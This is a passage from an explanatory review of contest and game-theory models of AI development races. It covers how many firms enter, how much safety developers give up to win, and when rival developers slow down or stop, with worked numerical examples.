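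Suppose that three firms value the prize at 1,000, 900 and 800, and that the top two behave as they would without the third. Spending 400 would give the third firm a 22% chance of winning, worth 178 on average. Spending 800 would give it an 80% chance, worth 640. It would lose money on average whatever amount it spent, so it stays out. The second firm only breaks even on average, so it also stays out if joining costs anything and it knows that the leader has joined.

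*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) extends this to several identical prizes. If the firms' cost ranking is the same at every level of performance, $m$ prizes attract at most $m+1$ contestants, and only $m$ of them expect to gain. A market with three dominant positions would thus have at most four active firms. More can take part if the ranking changes with the level of performance. In Siegel's example, three firms lobby for one monopoly. One can reach a modest level of influence cheaply because of its earlier investments but has higher costs than its rivals at high levels, and all three compete. An AI developer with excellent data and expensive computing might be in a similar position.

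Lottery contests leave more room for weaker firms. If joining is free, Corchón's condition for taking part implies that a newcomer facing two equal rivals will compete as long as its cost per unit of effort is less than twice theirs. The limit falls to 1.5 times their cost with three rivals and 1.125 times with nine, so a newcomer to a field of many strong firms must be almost as efficient as they are.

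### A model that predicted few teams

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems as generally as people can. Armstrong and colleagues had found that more teams can make a race more dangerous, and Naudé and Dimitri wanted to know what determines the number of teams. In their model, if team $i$ invests $x_i$ and its rival invests $x_j$, team $i$ wins with probability

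$$p_i=a_i\,\frac{x_i}{b_i+x_i+x_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and $b_i$ measures how hard the research is. Because of $b_i$, a team may fail even with no rival. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, not its profit, and invests until it just breaks even.

With a prize of $V$ and costs measured in dollars, a team breaks even when total investment by both teams reaches $a_iV-b_i$. Naudé and Dimitri call this limit, in their own units, the team's competition coefficient. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and $b$ is 100 for both teams, while $a$ is 0.5 for one team and 0.45 for the other. Their limits are then 400 and 350. The stronger team keeps investing until the total reaches 400. At that level the weaker team would lose money on every dollar it invested, so it invests nothing. The stronger team therefore invests the full 400,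 wins with probability 40% and makes no profit on average.

Likewise, with any number of teams, only those tied for the highest coefficient take part. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of teams competing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large. They noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning, and estimated that there were about six serious contenders, even including Chinese firms.

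This prediction depends heavily on what the teams want. If the stronger team in the example maximises profit instead, it invests only 45 and the weaker team invests 305. Both take part, and the weaker team is six times as likely to win as the stronger one. Naudé and Dimitri prove this result, but their literature review reverses it, saying that more firms compete when the leading firm cares only about winning. The model also lets any difference between teams, however small, exclude the weaker one, and nobody could measure the coefficients of real developers that precisely. It therefore supports the prediction of a small field less strongly than the conclusion suggests.

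A second prize, for an advanced AI that falls short of dominance, raises every team's limit. If $a$ were only 0.05 in the example, the limit would be negative and nobody would invest. A second prize worth 400, which a team could win with a probability of up to 30%, would raise the limit to 70 and bring a team in. A tax on the winner lowers the limit, and in the original example an 80% tax would keep both teams out. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) returned to the problem in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, which models how a government could steer such a race towards a better AGI. They again identified the teams' goals and a possible second prize as the factors that may matter most.

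### What draws more firms in

Private knowledge is one reason why more firms may enter. Suppose that ten firms face an all-pay auction and that each privately values the prize at between 0 and 1,000, with every value equally likely. A firm with a value of $v$ that is only just willing to join will win only if the other nine all stay out, so

$$v\left(\frac{v}{1000}\right)^9=10$$

Firms enter if their value is above 631, which gives 3.7 entrants on average. If all the values were public and the strongest firm had entered, no other firm would pay to enter.

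Firms may also misjudge their own ability. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* proves that more overconfidence always brings in more entrants, a pattern that also appears in laboratory experiments. With an overconfidence factor of $\lambda$, each firm expects a profit of $\lambda^2V/(\lambda+n-1)^2$ before the entry cost. Setting this equal to $F$ gives

$$n=1+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac VF}-1\right)$$

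In the running example, ten firms enter when they judge themselves correctly, and nineteen enter when each believes its effort counts double. In both cases each entrant spends 90 on competing and 10 on joining. The nineteen firms therefore spend 1,900 on a prize of 1,000. Each expects to break even but loses 47 on average.

Overconfident firms can also drive out realistic ones. If five or more firms each believe that their effort counts double, together they spend more than the prize is worth, and a firm with correct beliefs does not enter even if entry is free. When overconfidence is extreme, the overconfident firms spend less, and the realistic firm enters.

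Dividing the prize also attracts entrants. Suppose the 1,000 is split into equal prizes, which are awarded one at a time by lottery. Each winner drops out, and the remaining firms' original spending counts again in the next draw. A single prize attracts ten firms, two prizes of 500 attract twelve, and five prizes of 200 attract eighteen. The extra prizes improve each firm's chance of winning something and give it less reason to outspend the others.

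The prospect of a buyout works like a prize for losing. If a buyer outside the contest will pay 6 for any losing firm, perhaps to hire its researchers, fifteen firms enter instead of ten. If the buyer will pay 10, losing firms recover their whole entry cost and the formula sets no limit on entry. In practice, buyers would run out of money or lose interest in the weaker firms.

Investors who hold stakes in many contestants can encourage entry by spreading risk. In the ten-firm lottery, someone who owns all of one firm puts in 100 and loses it nine times out of ten. An investor who owns a tenth of every firm also puts in 100 but is certain to get 100 back. A cautious investor who would never finance one firm alone might therefore finance a share of all ten.

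But a stake in existing firms also makes a newcomer less attractive to an investor, because some of the newcomer's expected winnings are taken from those firms. When a tenth firm joins, the other nine together lose 21 in expected profit. An investor who already owns a fifth of each of them loses about 4, so a newcomer that would otherwise just break even is no longer worth financing.

Konrad shows that shared ownership can keep even the strongest firm out of a contest. In an all-pay auction where three firms value the prize at 100, 95 and 80, the strongest expects a profit of 5 if it enters. If it owns 45% of the second firm, it does better by staying out. Two firms still compete, now the second and third, and the second expects a profit of 15, of which the strongest receives 6.75.

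A strong desire to beat rivals reduces entry too. Morgan and colleagues consider contestants who care about how much more they earn than everyone else, including those who stay out. With twenty potential entrants and the usual prize and entry cost, their formulas give eight entrants instead of ten. Each spends 115 on competing instead of 90, which makes the contest less attractive to others.

### What keeps firms out

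A higher entry cost reduces the number of firms, but less than proportionally. In the lottery contest, quadrupling the cost from 10 to 40 halves the number from ten to five. If the prize also quadruples, ten firms still enter. The rising cost of training a frontier model should therefore deter newcomers only if it grows faster than the prize they expect to win.

A leader with a large advantage deters entry more strongly. Suppose that the leader's effort counts $a$ times as much as that of any follower, and that everyone knows this. In the lottery contest, each of $k$ followers wins with probability $1/(ak+1)$ and expects a profit of $V/(ak+1)^2$ before its entry cost. Followers therefore enter until

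$$k=\frac1a\left(\sqrt{\frac VF}-1\right)$$

In the running example, the number of followers that join is $9/a$, rounded down, where $a$ is how many times as much the leader's effort counts as a follower's. Nine followers join a leader with no advantage, three join a leader whose effort counts triple, and none join once it counts more than nine times as much. With a threefold advantage, the four firms spend 520 in total, and the leader expects to keep the remaining 480. The rule that entrants together spend nearly the whole prize holds only when they are roughly equal.

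A head start can have the same effect as an advantage in efficiency. Siegel describes a firm that begins so far ahead that its strongest rival would have to spend at least the value of the prize to catch up. In one equilibrium, nobody invests and the leading firm wins the prize.

A firm that moves first can also try to create such a lead. In the lottery contest, a firm that visibly commits 810 before anyone else decides leaves a newcomer unable to recover its entry cost of 10. The first mover then wins the prize alone and makes 180 after paying its own entry cost. Perez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games*, found that whether a firm can pre-empt rivals this way depends on how spending translates into chances of winning. Pre-emption is harder when research is unpredictable, which corresponds to a lower $r$. If $r$ is 0.5, a newcomer's first few billion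 give it a useful chance of winning, and the first mover would have to commit about 24,000, or 24 times the value of the prize, to keep it out.

A firm may also delay entry to learn from its rivals, so its absence does not necessarily mean it has given up.

### What a list of firms should show

To test these models, a list of firms should include only those that have paid the cost of training models near the frontier, with the date each one joined, its outlays and what became of it. A start-up that has raised money but trained nothing comparable has not yet entered. On such a list, the theories would leave different marks:

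- If the race is decisive and everyone can see the ranking, the number of active firms should exceed the number of dominant positions by at most one, unless the firms' advantages differ in kind. Firms that fall behind should stop training frontier models altogether.
- If outcome noise draws firms in, there should be many entrants with small outlays each. In the example, a fall in $r$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number of firms by five and cuts what each spends on competing by almost nine tenths.
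- If overconfidence draws them in, the number should rise without a matching fall in outlays per firm, and investors as a group should later lose money.
- If entry costs are the main limit and the prize is steady, the number of firms should halve each time those costs quadruple. A number that holds steady while costs rise would imply that the expected prize is rising just as fast, or that something else is attracting firms.
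- If a known lead deters entry, newcomers should be rare while one firm is far ahead and more common when the top firms are close.
- If buyouts support entry, losing firms should sell for a large part of what they spent on joining, and entry should slow when buyers withdraw.
- If Naudé and Dimitri are right, the number of serious contenders should remain at about half a dozen or fewer, even as the prize grows.

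## How much safety contestants give up to win in theory

A developer that wants to win can cut its safety effort instead of raising more money. It gets the whole benefit of the cut, but if its AI then causes a disaster, its rivals and everyone else suffer too. Uncertainty about who is ahead affects this choice through luck, which changes how much a cut improves the developer's chance of winning, and through secrecy, which changes what the developer knows when it decides.

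### Capability against caution

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level $s$, and the winner's $s$ is the chance that its AI works safely. Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to $\mu$ equally likely. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. When $e$ is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

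A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point. That gain can decide almost any race if capabilities run from 0 to 1, but far fewer if they run from 0 to 4. Skill therefore matters more than risk-taking when $\mu$ is high.

Suppose first that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s$, the laggard can win only with a level below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is then worth just under $s-\Delta$ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The laggard holds back as long as

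$$(1-e)s\ge s-\Delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it ahead, which is its capability lead divided by enmity, $\Delta/e$, capped at 1. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance falls to 60% if enmity is 0.5, and the leader takes every precaution if enmity is 0.2 or less.

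Now suppose that neither team knows any capability, not even its own. Both choose the same $s$, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s-(1-e)s$, or $es$. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and the cost balance when

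$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac12\qquad\text{or}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{2e}$$

again with a maximum of 1.

In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams, a team with capability $x$ chooses a safety level of $x/(1+e)$, up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones.

The table shows the overall chance of disaster for an enmity of 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

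| What teams know | Two teams, $\mu=1$ | Two teams, $\mu=4$ | Five teams, $\mu=1$ | Five teams, $\mu=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Only their own | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The figures for public capabilities follow from the gap between the top two teams. With two teams and $\mu=1$, the gap averages one third, so the leader's safety level also averages one third. With $\mu=4$, the leader is more than one point ahead in 56% of races and takes every precaution. In the other 44%, the risk averages about one half, so the average risk across all races is 23%.

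### Why knowledge hurts

A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether a cut in safety would change the result. Take two such teams with $\mu=4$ and $e=1$, both at full safety. If one cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 2.5 percentage points, but it also adds 10 points of disaster risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. The cut isn't worth making, so both teams stay at full safety and the race is perfectly safe.

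If the teams learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are nearly level, and a leader that is only 0.1 ahead has to drop its safety level to 0.1 to stay in front. Other teams find that they are far apart, but they were already taking every precaution, so they cannot become any safer. When $\mu$ is 1, the teams were not already taking every precaution, so those that are far apart do become more careful, but not by enough to offset the safety that the close pairs give up.

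When skill matters a lot, the risk is lower if each team knows only its own capability than if all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. Doubling $\mu$ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 8% to 2% when capabilities are private, but only from 23% to 12% when they are public.

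The paper's formulas only partly support the claim in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but when $\mu$ and $e$ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their discussion and suggest that teams should share information when capability matters little and enmity is low.

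Adding teams usually raises the risk, as the table shows. But if $\mu$ is 10 and capabilities are private, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three conditions, and sharing the prize has the same effect as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 1, $\mu$ is 1 and capabilities will become public. Without a pledge, each firm expects a payoff of only 0.17, since the race usually ends in disaster. If both pledge the whole prize to causes they value at 0.6, neither gains anything by winning, so both take every precaution and each expects a payoff of 0.6. But a firm that has just won such a prize may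 be powerful enough to break its promise.

### When the leader can lose by bad luck

In this model, the highest score wins for certain, as in an all-pay auction. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, keeps the same choices and payoffs for two competing states, but a state whose score is higher by $k$ wins with probability $P=1/(1+e^{-mk})$. This is the earlier formula for a leader's chances, with decisiveness, $m$, replacing $1/\sigma$. Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. When $m$ is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

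The effect of luck is easiest to work out when both capabilities are public and enmity is 1. A state then cares only about its chance of winning safely, $sP$. If it cuts its safety level by a small $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $mP(1-P)\varepsilon$. It gains that amount times $s$ and loses $P\varepsilon$, so it stops cutting when

$$s=\frac{1}{m(1-P)}$$

Two equally capable states each win half the time, so they choose a safety level of $2/m$. If $m$ is 2 or less, they take every precaution even though the race is close. Solving the condition for both states at once gives the results below for a capability gap of 0.5.

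| Decisiveness $m$ | Risk when level | Leader's safety with a gap of 0.5 | Laggard's safety | Risk with a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.72 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% |
| No luck | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

Luck lowers the risk most when the states are equally capable. Moving from no luck to $m=4$ halves the risk in that case, but lowers it by only eleven percentage points when the capability gap is 0.5. With that gap, a little luck can raise the risk, because at $m=10$ a laggard that takes almost no precautions wins one race in five. This may be why Emery-Xu, Park and Trager could prove less about decisiveness when capabilities are public. They proved that a more decisive race is always more dangerous when capabilities are private or unknown, unless the risk is zero. For public capabilities, they proved only that a fully decisive race is more dangerous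 than one decided by a coin toss, and in their simulations the risk falls slightly as $m$ rises above 20.

Publishing capabilities reduces the pressure to cut corners when states are far apart and increases it when they are close. Luck also determines which effect is stronger. When small leads decide the race, the harm from close pairs is greater. As luck becomes more important, close pairs quickly become more careful, so publishing does less harm. Secrecy doesn't bring the same improvement, because a weak state that cannot see its rival still cuts corners in case the rival is weak too, and luck now lets it win more often.

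Public information is therefore safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that luck hardly affects who wins. In the main example, with $\mu=1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer at $m=6$, where a state whose score is half a point higher wins 95% of the time.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that knowledge is dangerous, because the two papers emphasise different comparisons. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager agree that knowing nothing is at least as safe as private knowledge. Their new result compares private knowledge with public knowledge, and in the older model either of those could be safer. For $\mu=1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, the older formulas give a risk of 20% when no capabilities are known and just under 50%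 with either private or public knowledge.

The comparison between private and public knowledge is probably more useful for policy. A state or company running a large research programme will almost inevitably learn something about its own ability, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager treat complete ignorance as a lower limit on what states know. But a government can influence how much rivals see of each other. Visibility also has a use that these single-decision models leave out, because developers that can watch each other can agree to slow down and punish any that cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model of pacing, examines this.

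Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate their results with historical races. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States, a close second, gave new priority to its delayed satellite programme. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret, and its rivals did not respond by building their own.

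These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because they mostly show how fast states built things rather than how many precautions they dropped. The paper's best example of decisiveness has a similar problem. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. Secrecy and spending grew once the path to a bomb became clearer. Publishing results is a sign that scientists were not yet racing, but it isn't a safety measure in the model's sense, and it might even have helped a rival build a dangerous weapon.

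### The frustrated laggard

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is most dangerous when the contestants are closely ranked. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a close race can be safer than an uneven one when contestants learn over time how to use a technology safely and each must decide whether to deploy it now or wait.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why. Suppose that a laggard which waits will certainly lose, at a cost of $e$, and that a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys an immature technology now, it wins with probability $q$ and causes a disaster with probability $d$. Otherwise it loses. Deploying is worthwhile if

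$$e>\frac{d}{q+d}$$

With a 10% chance of disaster, a laggard with a 40% chance of winning takes the gamble if its enmity is above 0.2, while one with a 2% chance does so only if its enmity is above 0.83. A laggard that is far behind therefore tends to give up, but one that is moderately behind and hates to lose is dangerous because it takes the gamble.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that closing the gap between leader and laggard makes the race safer when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. Once such a laggard catches up, it may understand the technology well enough to deploy something equally powerful with a much smaller chance of disaster, and it no longer expects to lose if it waits. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so closing the gap makes the race more dangerous.

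The same reasoning explains why safety research can backfire, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose the laggard has an enmity of 0.15 and a 40% chance of winning. At a disaster risk of 10%, it doesn't deploy, so it causes no disasters. If researchers halve the risk to 5%, deploying becomes worthwhile, and the actual chance of a disaster rises from zero to 5%. Further research would then reduce the danger, since the laggard is already deploying, so risk compensation is a weaker objection to safety research than to stopping it halfway.

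### When the loser's precautions matter too

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. With public capabilities and an enmity of 1, the laggard's equilibrium safety level is zero, but this adds no risk in the model because the laggard never builds anything. In reality, a developer that is about to lose may already have trained and tested dangerous systems.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager make overall safety a weighted average, in which the winner's safety level has weight $\gamma$ and the loser's has weight $1-\gamma$. With no knowledge of capabilities, an enmity of 1, $\mu=1$ and no luck, each state chooses a safety level of $\gamma/2$. The risk is then 50% if only the winner's safety matters and 75% if both states' safety matters equally. In the second case, precautions still reduce a state's chance of winning by just as much, but if it wins they add only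 half as much to overall safety, so it takes fewer of them.

At the other extreme, the risk depends only on the least careful contestant. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. A looser version is more powerful and more likely to win a Tullock contest, but past an unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone.

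The most reckless player sets the level of danger, so a more careful rival can loosen its restrictions and improve its chances of winning without adding risk. In every equilibrium where players don't randomise, all players therefore choose the same restrictions, even if some care much less than others about winning. Which levels of restriction are possible depends on the player that values winning most, but having no restrictions is always an equilibrium.

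Let $\pi$ be the value of winning to the most eager player, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe, and let $\alpha$ be the decisiveness of the contest. With $N$ players, they can stop loosening their restrictions only where an extra 1% of power would lower everyone's chance of survival by at least

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha\pi}{1+\pi/N}\ \text{per cent}$$

If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe and $\alpha$ is 1, this is 0.024% for two players and 0.009% for ten. If $\alpha$ is 10, it rises to 0.24% for two players. Players who care far more about survival than about winning can therefore still be very reckless if a small advantage in power is decisive.

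Polborn concludes that recklessness is highest with two rivals and falls as more players join, because one player's extra power is then less likely to change who wins. But under the formula, this depends on the size of the prize. When $\pi$ is above 1, meaning that players care more about winning than about surviving, three rivals are more reckless than two.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

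Polborn reached a different result about the number of rivals in a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe once someone succeeds goes up.

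A lottery contest shows one reason for this. If $n$ equal firms spend a total of $X$ on speed, an extra unit raises a firm's chance of winning by $(1-1/n)/X$. This gain is zero for a single firm, because it has no rivals, $0.5/X$ for each of two firms and $0.9/X$ for each of ten. For a given $X$, each firm therefore gains more by moving a unit from safety to speed when there are more firms, because more of the advantage comes at the expense of others.

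The model also has a critical market size. When the number of firms exceeds it, the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence changes from positive to negative for the firm that does it, but the firms still race.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 40 on average. If more competition raises the chance to 40%, winning is worth 60 minus 80, or −20. But a firm that lets an equally dangerous rival win expects −80, since it faces the same risk of catastrophe without any chance of the prize. Winning is still 60 better than losing, so the firm races even though it would prefer that nobody built the technology. In this example, the expected value of winning turns negative when the risk passes one third, and the critical market size is the number of firms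 that raises the risk to that level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of a two-player race, describes a similar trap.

This could explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. Dziuda argues in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that would suffer the harm anyway may as well take part and hope to win. But this behaviour doesn't prove that the warnings are sincere, because a firm that thought the risk was negligible would invest too.

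More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can reduce the risk below that size because firms put some of them into safety, but they increase it above that size. Limiting every developer's access to chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded field or increase it in a small one. The researchers also found that a public project that put safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious.

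Gan offers a way to reconcile the results about the number of firms. If adding labs leaves the total hazard at a given research effort unchanged, each lab races harder as others join. If each additional lab adds its own fixed hazard, individual labs may slow down, as in Polborn's earlier model. Total risk still rises in the calibrated examples, however, so restraint by individual labs is a poor guide to the industry's safety.

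### Does safety always cost speed?

All these models assume that precautions make a contestant less likely to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* explicitly describes development without regard for safety as faster and easier. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that safe developers bear an extra cost and advance more slowly. In its basic version, though, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which gives that developer a stronger reason to be careful than if the harm fell on everyone and a rival might cause it anyway.

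The amount of speed lost for each unit of safety is a guess in every model. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers the score by exactly one unit. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager list the trade-off they assume as a limitation and cite related work in which states choose more safety when the trade-off is curved. They also note that uncertainty about whether safety research works could lead cautious states to invest less in it. Another limitation they note is that the states in their model have fixed budgets and cannot stay out of the race.

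Some safety effort need not slow research. In Gan's scenario, a developer could free up compute for safety research by giving less to customers. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54% while the labs keep racing. The reduction is real but small for five times the effort, partly because safety research has diminishing returns in the model. Half of what a lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows only with the square root of the safety share.

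Even if safety does cost speed, a developer that fears disaster won't always make the trade. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay on a two-player race, derives a simple test. A developer should move resources from safety to capability only if

$$\frac{\text{relative fall in its chance of a safe AI}}{\text{relative rise in its chance of winning}}<\text{relative loss if the rival wins}$$

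The loss on the right includes the possibility that the rival causes a disaster. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, each has an 80% chance of building a safe AI, and each values the other's safe success at half its own. The right side is then one half. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 51% is a relative rise of 2%, so it justifies a relative fall in safety of at most 1%, from 80% to 79.2%.

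The right side can be negative. Suppose a developer's AI would be safe 60% of the time and its rival's 90% of the time, and the developer values its own success at 1 and the rival's at 0.8. Losing is then worth 0.72 to the developer and winning only 0.6, so it should become more careful, even if that makes it less likely to win.

The severe races to the bottom come from assuming that the higher score always wins. A tiny cut in safety can then turn certain defeat into certain victory, so the left side of the test is almost zero. A reader's comment on the essay uses this to explain why knowledge is harmful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Ignorance blurs the line between winning and losing. Anything else that blurs it, such as luck or a market with room for several firms, should make extra knowledge less dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's results support this prediction for luck.

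Another comment on the essay points out that developers earn money and attract staff each time they release a slightly stronger model, not only when they win a final prize. This gives them a steady incentive to favour capability even if no single release decides the race. Luck in the final result would do little to weaken that incentive.

The test, as corrected by one of the essay's readers, also predicts how a developer should respond to a more reckless rival. Suppose the developer cares only about whether the AI is safe, not about who builds it. Suppose also that fully copying the rival's priorities would give it a 50% chance of winning, and that each equal step towards them raises its chance of winning by a fixed amount and lowers its safety by a fixed amount. It should then give up safety only if its chance of winning is below 25%, and stop when the chance reaches 25%. A developer that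 starts at 10% closes three eighths of the gap between its own safety level and the rival's, while one that starts at 30% gives up nothing. The threshold is the same however reckless the rival is. As with the frustrated laggard, the pressure to cut corners comes from being behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same pattern among human players.

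## When contestants slow down or stop in theory

In most of the models above, a developer chooses its safety level once and cannot react to its rivals. Real developers can change speed every month and watch their rivals. This matters when a disaster would end everyone's profits, because a firm that would never stop alone may prefer to stop if its rival stops too.

### Profit growth against hazard

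Fudenberg and Koh assume that the two firms develop their technology at the same steady speed until each stops for good, and that each loses profit when its rival advances. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike while either firm is advancing the frontier, but not after both have stopped. The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. For example, a constant hazard of 20% a year means an 18% chance of disaster within a year.

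If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing for another day raises all the firm's future profits by a small percentage but carries a small chance of losing them all. The firm should continue as long as the yearly percentage growth in its profits exceeds the hazard, the yearly rate at which it risks that loss. If continuing raises profits by 30% a year, the firm continues at a hazard of 20% and stops at 40%.

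In one of their examples, a firm's profit equals the value of a market, which grows by 30% a year as the firm's technology improves, multiplied by the firm's share of it. The share depends on the gap between the two technologies and on decisiveness, $\gamma$. While the rival stands still, the firm's profit grows at an annual rate of

$$0.3+\gamma\times(\text{rival's market share})$$

The second term comes from customers taken from the rival. With $\gamma=1$, profit grows by 80% a year if the firms are level and by 40% if the firm already has 90% of the market. A close rival therefore gives a firm more reason to continue than a distant one.

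In the example, the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The table shows where the firms might stop, with the model's units of time read as years.

| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common date for both firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Any actual rival is at least that advanced, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue. The upper bound is where a firm level with its rival would stop even if it believed the rival was about to stop developing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the more advanced firm stops between these two points, provided each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

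Competition therefore takes the technology well past the point that would suit both firms, but only up to a limit. Outcome noise lowers that upper bound. If $\gamma$ falls from 1 to one half, the upper bound drops from 3.5 years to 2.5 and the chance of disaster drops from 78% to 58%.

### Seeing a rival stop

The upper bound holds because firms can see each other stop. Once the race reaches that bound, a firm that sees its rival stop will stop too, because pulling further ahead is no longer worth the hazard. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping first. Before the bound, stopping first doesn't end the race, because the remaining firm would rather use the chance to pull ahead. The argument also holds for more than two firms.

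Suppose news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses customers to the rival, which is still advancing, and the disaster can still occur. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worthwhile and both firms may race until the disaster happens.

Fudenberg and Koh work out the critical delay for firms already past the upper bound. A year of a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate $\alpha$, a year of its rival's development lowers it at a rate $\beta$, and the hazard is a constant $\lambda$. With a discount rate of $r$, endless racing is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

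$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 50%, $\beta$ at 25%, $r$ at 10% and a hazard of 100% a year, this delay is 15 years. At a hazard of 60%, it is 7 years. Both are far longer than the months for which a developer might keep a model secret, so in this example secrecy alone would not keep rational rivals racing forever.

Even a short delay in detecting that a rival has stopped does some harm, though. Once stopping first is worthwhile, each firm would still rather stop second, so both hold out for a while. The time they lose this way shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in detection. After one firm stops, the other continues until it finds out. If the hazard is 100% a year and detection takes six months on average, there is a one-in-three chance that the disaster happens before the second firm learns that the first has stopped.

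### Trust

These results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm fear that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Trust is then the probability that the rival is rational. In the example with a hazard of 100%, and an average detection delay of four years, there are three zones:

- Below about 7% trust, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain.
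- Between 7% and 30%, two rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever. Each would stop at a common date that both expected, but neither would stop first.
- Above 30%, stopping first becomes worthwhile when the rival seems likely enough to hold out. Two rational firms are then unlikely to race forever, and the limit on that probability falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

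Faster detection makes stopping first safer, but it can also break up an agreement to stop together. In an example where trust is 8.3% and payoffs are in multiples of current annual profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop now and 1.18 if both race forever. A firm that stops alone against a rival that never stops gets 0.74.

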